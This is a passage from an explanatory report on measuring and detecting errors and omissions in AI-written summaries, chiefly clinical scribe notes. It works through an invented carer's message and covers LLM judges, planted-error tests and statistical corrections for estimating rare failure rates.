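The results are closer together when audits count notes with errors instead of individual errors. The panel confirmed at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), by Taylor and others, physicians who used a scribe with real patients found omissions in 18% of the notes they reviewed. The similarity may be a coincidence, because these physicians reviewed notes of their own consultations under a different standard.

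That study also shows how much a severity threshold matters. In summer 2024, 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them, rating how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. According to Medical Economics (2026), they found hallucinations in 11.5% of the notes and material included by accident in 9.3%, but 94.7% had no significant error, so the vendor could report an error rate of 5.3%. Counting every error in the same notes would give a rate of at least 18%, and perhaps as much as 40% if the different kinds of error rarely occurred together.

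### How far to trust the audit

Fox and colleagues published their audit as a preprint. They ran it only once, so nobody knows how much the rate would change if they repeated it with the same models. The audit involved no real patients, whose consultations are often longer and messier.

Claude Opus 5 found the candidate errors and then helped to judge them. It rejected 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5, so it does not appear to have been lenient towards its own suggestions. A more serious problem is that any error Claude missed in the first step could not be counted. Claude also discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant, and nobody checked those decisions.

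The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they benefit if buyers conclude that error rates need careful evaluation. They disclose this and have released their prompts, their code and the transcript evidence for every finding. They did not release the notes or name the scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't recalculate the published rates for each product.

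These limits make 31.3% an uncertain estimate of how often scribes fail in clinics. They matter less for the experiment with the two instructions, because both reviews covered the same candidates from the same notes.

### What a comparable rate has to state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate. Two suppliers could both comply with figures that mean different things. To make a rate comparable, an auditor would have to publish:

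- **The unit.** Asgari and colleagues reported errors per sentence, while other audits count errors per consultation or per item in the note.
- **The inputs.** These include the type of consultation, whether the tool had the patient's record, and the date. None of the three scribes in the audit showed a version number, and their makers update them continuously.
- **The errors that the auditors looked for.** Fox's team did not search for stigmatising language, so its absence from their results does not mean that the notes had none.
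- **The full review instruction.** It should cover inferences, facts in the wrong section and the severity threshold. One vendor advertised that its tool captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.
- **The reviewers.** For a model, this means the exact version. For people, it means their training, their links to the vendor and how often they agreed with each other.
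- **The rate for human notes under the same standard.** In one vendor's study, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The first figure looks much worse without the second.

Sample size also matters. The 115 notes in the experiment gave a rate of 27.8%, but the true rate for such notes could plausibly be between about 21% and 37%. A sample of that size is too small to reliably distinguish between two scribes whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

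A hospital choosing between two scribes could avoid many of these problems by giving both the same consultations and reviewing all the notes under the same instruction. It should then repeat the review with a more lenient or more sceptical instruction, because a scribe that scores better under only one instruction may not be the better product.

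## How can a bad summary be detected?

Some detection methods start from the summary and look for its statements in the source. Others start from the source and look for its facts in the summary, and they find different errors. Suppose a carer leaves this (invented) message for a doctor:

> Mrs Hale, 82, fell in her kitchen on Tuesday. She needs help on the stairs. She may have missed some of her heart tablets. She is allergic to penicillin. A nurse will visit on Friday.

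A tool summarises it as follows:

> Mrs Hale, 82, fell in her kitchen on Tuesday. She has missed some of her heart tablets. A nurse will visit on Friday morning.

The summary states a possibility as fact ("has missed"), adds a time of day ("morning") and leaves out the penicillin allergy and the help on the stairs.

### Checking each claim

Several of the audits described earlier split each summary into single claims and tested whether the source supported them. For the message, the result would look like this:

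| Claim in the summary | What the message states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale is 82 | The same | Supported |
| She fell in her kitchen on Tuesday | The same | Supported |
| She has missed some of her heart tablets | She may have missed some | Not supported |
| A nurse will visit on Friday | The same | Supported |
| The visit will be in the morning | Nothing about the time | Not addressed |

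The check finds both faults in what the summary states, but not the missing allergy.

The three verdicts come from *VeriFact* by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), a system that checks text about a patient against the hospital record. A record can be far longer than a carer's message, so the system works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as simple claims.
2. It does the same with every note in the patient's record and stores the resulting facts in a database.
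3. For each claim, a search picks out the most relevant facts.
4. The model compares the claim with those facts and gives a verdict and a reason.

In one summary, a patient needed a breathing tube "due to worsening septic shock". The system rejected this claim because, according to the record, doctors had inserted the tube for procedures. However, the model may reject a true claim if the search in step 3 misses the relevant fact.

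To test the system, three clinicians labelled each statement from the summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. The majority label was used, and additional clinicians settled three-way splits. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset of 13,070 statements. The preprint reports 92.7% agreement between the best version of the system and the clinicians' verdicts. Fox and colleagues cite 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%) for the published paper in the journal *NEJM AI*.

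The system's 93.2% agreement with clinicians is a good result, but high agreement is easy to reach when most claims are supported. In the preprint's worked example, the system found support for 27 of 30 claims. If that share is typical, a checker that labelled every claim "supported" would agree with the clinicians about 90% of the time and find no errors. A hospital therefore can't tell from this figure what share of unsupported claims the system would catch.

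The clinicians also often disagreed about the claims that matter most, those that at least one of them had judged "not supported". For claims from AI-written summaries, they agreed on these only 34.0% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. Some drop is inevitable, because this subset leaves out the claims that every clinician judged supported. But if the figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, a claim on which one of three differed from the other two would score 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported.

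Less demanding checks compare the whole summary with the whole source. Schmidtová and colleagues tested such checks on short hotel highlights. The share of a highlight's words that also appear in the hotel's description had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who saw an error. A small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another reached 0.67, while an older model of the same type reached only 0.08. Measuring word overlap takes almost no computation, but it can miss a changed qualifier or negation. For example, seven of the eight words in "She has missed some of her heart tablets" are in the carer's message.

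### Asking a judge to mark the faulty words

A second method uses a language model as a judge. The model is given the source, the summary, definitions of the error types and a severity scale, and must copy out each faulty passage and give its type, its severity and a reason. A good judge would mark "has missed" as a changed meaning of high severity, since the doctor might blame the fall on the missed tablets and stop looking for other causes. It would mark "morning" as an unsupported claim of low severity. Unlike a single score for the whole summary, these marks show a reviewer where to look.

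*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges recognise each type of error. Annotators labelled the errors in summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and four models then looked for the same errors. The table gives the two strongest models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50%.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
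|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a whole turn of the conversation | 83% | 60% |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Presents a speaker's claim as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Adds its own explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Confuses the speakers | 71% | 73% |
| Links the wrong items together | 69% | 54% |
| Adds something nobody said | 63% | 65% |
| Changes the meaning | 55% | 52% |

For changed meaning, the two smaller models scored 52% and 48%, so none of the four did much better than guessing. This category covers exaggerations and questions rewritten as statements, and would include "has missed". Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models count less rewording as an error than the annotators, who were moderately harsh. Some of the missed errors may therefore be harmless. Most types of error appeared in only 15% to 30% of the 192 summaries, so differences of a few points between the models mean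 little. Both models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Judges also disagree with people about which words are wrong, but people disagree with each other too. Schmidtová and colleagues had two groups of crowd workers mark errors in the same hotel highlights and measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if two sets of marks match completely. When any overlap counted as a match, the two groups scored 0.34 against each other for highlights of longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. GPT-4o scored 0.19 and 0.26 against the two groups for the longer descriptions, and 0.27 and 0.29 for the shorter. The paper concludes that no model reached the human level, but for shorter descriptions GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

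However, the human level was low, with only 24% of the crowd workers passing a check with two planted errors, although the researchers paid a bonus for passing. Two of the models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed. GPT-4o marked far too much, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini was usually right but marked very little. When the researchers told the models to be more lenient, they marked more errors.

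Judges appear to perform much better when they only have to score a summary as a whole. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare, describes a test by Croxford and others in which o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. As with the leaderboards' judges, such scoring is more useful for comparing tools than for approving a particular summary.

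Severity grades need a written standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had models grade the importance of details in medical consultations. Without a rubric, agreement between two models was 0.18, barely above chance. With a rubric that defined critical, supporting and peripheral facts, it was 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and different details. Two clinicians later used the same rubric to grade 32 audit findings, divided between them. Their grades matched the audit's on 25 findings and differed by one grade on the other seven.

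### Planting errors to see what a detector misses

All of these tests rely on people to decide which summaries are faulty. A tester can avoid this by starting from a correct summary and planting the errors. For Mrs Hale, the correct version could be:

> Mrs Hale, 82, fell in her kitchen on Tuesday and needs help on the stairs. She may have missed some of her heart tablets and is allergic to penicillin. A nurse will visit on Friday.

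The tester makes three faulty copies of the correct summary. One omits the allergy, one says "has missed" instead of "may have missed", and one adds the word "morning". The detector checks all four versions, unlabelled. The tester repeats this with many sources. The detector's sensitivity is the share of faulty copies it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct versions it does not flag. Both measures are necessary because a detector that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

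The tester should also report sensitivity separately for each type of error. If a detector flagged 80 of 100 copies with an addition and 10 of 100 with a deletion, its overall sensitivity would be 45%, which would hide that it misses 90% of deletions.

Fox and colleagues built a test of this kind for clinical notes, with 298 notes that lack a specific fact and 202 that contain an added or altered one. Each is paired with the same note without the planted error. They had to repair clinicians' notes before using them as the error-free versions, because when they had models compare 98 such notes from public datasets with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were about 11 per note in one dataset and 7 in the other.

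Deleting every trace of a fact from a note was also difficult. In 44% of attempts, the result failed a check by other models, mostly because the note still contained the fact or no longer read naturally.

The researchers then tested eight versions of a judge that reads the transcript and the whole note and gives one verdict. They varied whether the judge had to look for missing information, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the faulty note below its twin, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. The eight versions scored 79% to 94% when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

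Detection is even harder in practice, because the judge has only one note and no second version to compare it with. When prompted for a yes/no verdict on whether the note was faithful and complete, the judge rejected 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues also tested a judge that their company uses commercially, whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes flagged from 13% to 26%, but the judge also flagged 12% of the clean notes.

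The result depends partly on the model. The main tests used one GPT model. A Gemini model that scored faithfulness and completeness in a single call flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 4% of the clean ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker can detect an unsupported claim by looking for it in the source. For the word "morning", it can search the message for a time and find none. The missing allergy leaves no words in the summary to look up, so the checker has to go through the source and decide whether each fact should have been included.

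Whether a summary leaves out something important depends on the reader. A doctor needs to know about the allergy before prescribing an antibiotic, but a neighbour who is only letting the nurse in mainly needs the day of the visit. A summary that omits the allergy could therefore be complete for the neighbour but dangerous for the doctor to rely on. By contrast, the word "morning" is unsupported by the source, whoever reads the summary.

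A checker who counts every omission as a failure doesn't have to decide what the reader needed, but most summaries will then fail. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73% of the conversation summaries they studied left out some detail, and 30% left out an entire turn. They call it unrealistic to require every detail, and leave more moderate standards to people who know what a particular summary is for.

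A detector can also learn from summaries that people wrote for the same purpose. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on hospital summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. The model learned to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. For a new AI summary, the system lists the sentences that a clinician would probably have included but the summary doesn't cover. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a language-model judge did, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. But clinicians don't always include what the reader needs, and if they habitually left out something important, the system would learn not to flag it.

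### Listing the facts first

Omissions are easier to find if the checker looks for specific facts instead of asking whether anything is missing. It first lists the facts in the source without seeing the summary, because otherwise it might list only what the summary mentions. It then grades each fact's importance to the reader and checks whether the summary includes it.

| Fact in the message | Importance to the doctor | In the summary? |
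|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale is 82 | Low | Yes |
| She fell in her kitchen on Tuesday | High | Yes |
| She needs help on the stairs | Medium | No |
| She may have missed some of her heart tablets | High | Partly |
| She is allergic to penicillin | High | No |
| A nurse will visit on Friday | Medium | Yes |

A simple rule is to flag the summary if any very important fact is missing. Here the flag would include the missing allergy, so the doctor would know what to look for. The added "morning" does not appear in the table, so the summary's claims also need to be checked.

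Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a series of separate model calls that list the facts, remove weak ones, grade the rest and check each against the note. It flags a note if a critical fact is absent. The second is a single prompt that tells one model to list the facts and check them before giving a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. An automatic prompt-improvement program wrote this prompt, which worked well only when the model was allowed to reason at sufficient length. The table compares both versions with judges that give one verdict on the whole note.

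| Detector | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on faithfulness and completeness, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score for faithfulness and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate calls to list, grade and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods are clearly better than the first two, but even the single prompt failed to flag almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. It caught 59% of critical omissions, compared with 40% for the separate calls, and costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45. However, it returns only a score, while the separate calls name the missing fact and quote the transcript.

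Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. A judge that gave one score for the whole note rated the faulty note below its twin 57% of the time. This rose to 63% when the judge had the list of facts but still gave a single score, and to 79% when a model gave a verdict on each fact. The *DIAL-SUMMER* results fit this explanation. GPT-5's best score there was for missing turns, and for that error the prompt asked about each turn separately.

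A detector that combines its verdicts into the share of facts present, then applies a cut-off, finds few errors. A typical note in the test had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. By contrast, a single missing allergy triggers the rule about critical facts.

One objection is that the separate calls resemble the way the researchers built the test, since both start by listing the facts in the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a simple fact-checking recipe with its own prompts separated faulty notes from their twins about as well. They also gave a physician co-author ten notes on which the separate calls and the best whole-note judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had given which verdict, the physician agreed with the separate calls every time. This is reassuring, but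 the sample was small and the physician had helped to design the study. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, from another group, adds support by reporting that a panel of language models can replicate experts' judgement of whether a clinical summary contains given facts.

When the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere in the note, both versions usually missed the deletion. The separate calls flagged none of 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. It is debatable whether these notes are faulty, since the information is still there. But in 55 of 61 such cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only the allergy section would miss it.

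The cut-offs also stopped working on real notes. Fox and colleagues tried both versions on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate calls flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit's sceptical reviewers rejected. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to set the cut-off using its own notes before relying on either method.

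Planted errors can be too easy to detect for other reasons. A whole-note judge separated 94% of the planted additions and alterations from their error-free versions, but scored 83% on errors from a dataset that physicians had labelled. The comparison is imperfect because the texts in that dataset came without a transcript.

### Changing one detail of the source

The methods so far check one summary at a time, so they can't show whether a tool treats similar people differently. To test this, an auditor changes "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he" in the carer's message, and nothing else, then runs the tool on both versions. If the summary for Mr Hale mentions the help on the stairs and the one for Mrs Hale does not, the auditor has found a difference without having to decide whether the summary should mention the help.

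One such pair could differ by chance, so the auditor needs many messages, or many runs of the same message, to show that the summaries leave out the stairs more often for women. Rickman's study of care records and the AI Forensics audit of Apple's model both used altered inputs at this scale. The method also can't find an error that the tool makes in both versions. If both summaries of the carer's message left out the penicillin allergy, the comparison would show no difference.

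A newer technique changes the source but keeps the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after the change. In its simplest form, for a summary of *n* tokens, the measure is

[log P(summary | original source) − log P(summary | altered source)] / *n*.

If "Friday" in the carer's message becomes "Monday", a summary that ends with a visit on Friday should become much less probable. If "penicillin" becomes "aspirin", the probability should hardly change, because the summary doesn't mention the allergy. A change close to zero therefore suggests that the summary omits the fact.

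One method uses a model's token probabilities to detect facts missing from a summary. It was tested on 80 matched pairs of summaries from QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts, where one summary in each pair covered a given fact and the other omitted it. Depending on the model, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a randomly chosen omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen covered fact, compared with 64% for the best method that used only the text. The method is also sensitive to wording, so it can give a misleading value when a summary covers the fact in different words. Someone has to choose which facts to test, and the model must reveal its token probabilities, which many commercial tools do not.

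Detectors could in principle also read a model's internal states, the numbers it computes in each layer before it picks a word. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced errors this way in small models that were summarising English news in other languages. It converted each layer's state into word probabilities and looked for names and figures that the final summary invented or left out. Signs of these errors tended to appear in the later layers, at about the same depth as the translation and the summary. The method would need changes before it could check new summaries, because it finds omissions by comparing the summary with a reference that already contains the right facts.

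## How is the rate of rare failures estimated?

A tool that fails once in a thousand summaries will show no failures in most tests of a few hundred, but will produce about a hundred failures in 100,000. To estimate such a rate, testers need either a very large sample or extra information, such as a judge's verdicts or knowledge of which inputs are hard.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* summaries in a row are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

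(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean summaries the bound is 1%, so the tool could still be failing on almost one summary in 100.

The next table shows how quickly the work grows if each summary takes ten minutes, the time a physician took in the test by Croxford and others.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean summaries needed | Reviewing time |
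|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 500,000 hours |

If the reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 summaries. Both bounds assume that the sample represents real use, that summaries fail independently and that the reviewers miss no failures.

A clean test can also be the most likely result for a tool that is certain to fail in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that *m* tests contain no case of a rare problem while *N* later uses contain at least one:

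(1 − *p*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ].

For a failure that affects one summary in 10,000, a test of 300 summaries and 100,000 summaries in use, this comes to 97%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more work than ruling out a given rate, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures found. With 100 failures, the margin of error is about a fifth of the estimate. If a tool fails once in 1,000 summaries, reviewers would need to check about 100,000 summaries to find 100 failures.

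### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Language-model judges are cheap enough to check samples of this size, but they make mistakes. When failures are rare, the summaries a judge wrongly flags can easily outnumber the real failures.

Take a tool with a true failure rate of 1% and a judge that flags 90% of the faulty summaries (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of the sound ones unflagged (its specificity). That is better than most of the judges described so far. On average, 10,000 summaries would give these results:

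| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound summaries | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.9% of the summaries, almost four times the true rate, and only 23% of its flags are real failures.

Someone who knows the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can work back to the true rate, θ. The flagged share, *f*, has two parts, the real failures that the judge catches and the sound summaries that it wrongly flags:

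*f* = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (*f* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Applied to the example, it gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%.

The result depends heavily on getting the specificity right:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated failure rate |
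|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% (both correct) | 1.0% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 98% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 96% | −0.15% |

A ten-point error in the judge's sensitivity barely changes the estimate, because only 1% of the summaries are faulty. A one-point error in its specificity, however, either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. If the specificity were 96%, the judge would have flagged about 4% of the summaries even if none were faulty, but it flagged only 3.9%.

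### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

In practice, testers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of summaries that both people and the judge have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. They estimate the share of correct answers, so their sensitivity is what this section calls specificity. Rewritten for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

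[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*s* + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*t*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of summaries that only the judge has checked, and the calibration set has *s* sound and *t* faulty summaries.

Suppose the tester in the example has a calibration set of 200 sound and 100 faulty summaries, and the judge's verdicts on 10,000 others. The estimate is 1% with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 4%. Uncertainty about specificity, the middle term, accounts for 97% of the variance before the division, so running the judge on a million more summaries would hardly narrow that range.

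Lee and colleagues therefore advise testers to label a pilot set of about ten sound and ten faulty summaries, then choose how many more of each to label. For the example, their rule gives about 14 sound summaries for every faulty one. A calibration set made up mostly of planted errors would be a poor choice here because it would contain too few sound summaries to estimate well how often the judge flags them.

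In simulations with a weaker judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration examples, the paper's interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at the few true values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

### Is the judge worth using?

People who can label a calibration set could instead estimate the failure rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human labels. The judge helps most when about half of all outputs are wrong and least when almost none are. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must have about 99% of each to give the more precise estimate.

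None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both tests concern which of two answers people prefer, and the true rates in such tests are much closer to one half than a failure rate of 1% is.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of verdict more efficiently. It starts from the judge's overall flag rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the calibration set. In the example, the judge flags 3.9% of summaries, which is 2.9 points more than people would, so the estimate is again 1%. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts and relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is poor.

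In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compare the methods on real votes between pairs of chatbots, using a random tenth of each dataset (40 to 50 votes) for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals for the share of votes won were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

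Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, so they did not test rare failures. But the formulas in the two papers also apply to the 1% example. The next table shows how many randomly chosen summaries people would have to label, according to those formulas, for a margin of error of half a percentage point if the judge could check an unlimited number.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
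| People alone | 1,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6,000 |
| PPI | 4,600 |
| PPI++ | 1,200 |

Even with a judge this good, the best method reduces the human work by only about a fifth, while the Rogan–Gladen correction quadruples that work. The correction makes more sense when testers already have a large calibration set from earlier work. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when failures are more common in the calibration set than in use, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI, by contrast, needs a calibration set representative of the summaries under test.

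### When the correction fails

That proviso often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when testers calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for different models. In one test, judges marked answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With one calibration for both models, the corrected estimate from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma only 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

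The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the formula magnified that gap. PPI++ with a separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true lead.

The size of this magnification depends on the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and faulty summaries at the same rate. The next table gives J for some judges from earlier sections, along with the approximate effect of a one-point error in specificity when the true failure rate is 1%.

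| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 97% | 0.87 | 1 point |
| GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding | 68% | 73% | 0.40 | 2 points |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts, for omissions in clinical notes | 37% | 94% | 0.31 | 3 points |
| Yes/no verdict on the whole note, for omissions | 40% | 68% | 0.09 | 12 points |

For omissions, then, the correction is close to useless with either judge, since the likely mistake is several times the rate itself.

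A company that updates its summarisation tool has the same problem as someone comparing two models. If the new version makes subtler errors, the judge's sensitivity drops, and the old calibration makes the new version look better than it is. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, stating whether the calibration came from the same model, and making weaker claims when J is low. A low J can be hard to detect if the calibration set is small.

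All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. The audits of AI scribes showed that the measured failure rate can differ several-fold depending on the review standard, and no statistical correction removes that dependence.

### Sampling by stratum

Testers who know which inputs are hard can sample the easy and hard groups, called strata, separately. The tool described in an earlier section fails on 0.5% of easy inputs, which make up 97% of its work, and on 20% of hard inputs, which make up the other 3%. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%.

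A random sample of 400 summaries would include only about 12 hard ones, too few to learn much about them. Suppose that a tester checks 200 from each stratum instead and finds the expected number of failures, one among the easy summaries and 40 among the hard. The raw rate is 41 out of 400, or about 10%, which is far too high because half the sample is hard. To correct it, the tester multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of real use and adds the results:

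0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20% = 1.1%.

The estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the single failure found in the easy stratum. The tester had a 37% chance of finding none, which would have lowered the estimate to 0.6%, and an 18% chance of finding two, which would have raised it to 1.6%. With one failure in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the easy stratum runs from almost zero to 2.8%. That uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.3%.

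An equal split between strata is therefore good for learning about hard inputs, but not much better than a random sample for estimating the overall failure rate. To estimate the overall rate more precisely, testers can use Neyman allocation, which sets each stratum's sample size in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate.

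| How the 400 checks are divided | Easy | Hard | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 388 | 12 | 0.52 points |
| Equally | 200 | 200 | 0.49 points |
| By Neyman's rule | 340 | 60 | 0.40 points |

Neyman's rule requires a guess at the failure rates the test is meant to measure, so testers usually start with a small pilot. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites several recent methods for dividing tests unequally, including one that approximates Neyman's rule for language models. Its own method allocates extra runs to prompts that have already been run a few times, to find failures that the first runs missed. Repeated runs matter for summaries too, because a tool may summarise a document correctly once and wrongly the next time.

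A judge's flags can also define the strata. In the example with 10,000 summaries, people could check all 387 flagged ones and find the 90 failures among them, which are 0.9% of all the summaries. Suppose they then checked 600 of the unflagged summaries and found nothing wrong, which has roughly an even chance of happening. By the 3/*n* bound, fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged summaries would be faulty, so the overall rate would be between 0.9% and 1.4%. This takes 987 checks, and the tester doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because people decide which flags are correct.

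### A published example

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, used strata to estimate how often language models mistranslate Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Major errors in this translation task are similar to those in summarisation, such as omitting essential content or reversing a negation. Three models each translated 15,493 passages, for a total of 46,479 translations.

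Metzger ranked all the translations by a risk score. A translation scored higher if the original had rare words and few stock phrases, if the other two models had translated it differently, or if its meaning was far from the original's on a numerical measure. He took all 500 of the riskiest translations and 500 from each of five other strata. Three language models judged every sampled translation against the original and a published human translation, and he used the majority verdict. The last column of the table shows each rate multiplied by the size of the stratum.

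| Stratum by risk score | Translations | Sampled | Major errors in the sample | Estimated major errors in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |
| Total | 46,479 | 3,000 | 6.9% | 1,363 |

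The raw rate of 6.9% falls to 2.9% after reweighting (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 3.5%). The risk score worked well at the very top of its range, but testing only the 500 translations it ranked riskiest would have missed about 90% of the major errors. More than a third of the major errors were in the bottom three strata.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, not the judges' mistakes. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations himself. The judges found major errors in 117 of these, and he agreed with 85. They missed six of the 91 translations in which he found major errors. If they were equally accurate on the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.3%. But he had picked many of the 500 because they were hard to classify, so this is only a rough indication that 2.9% is too high.

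### Forecasting failures that never appear in a test

Even a well-planned sample will probably contain no failures of a kind rarer than about one in 10,000. Some researchers therefore try to predict such failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's output varies between runs. A query that gave a safe answer once might give a dangerous answer in one run out of 500. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability is very low for most queries, so much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest.

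Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of every query in the test, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular output from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the small values.
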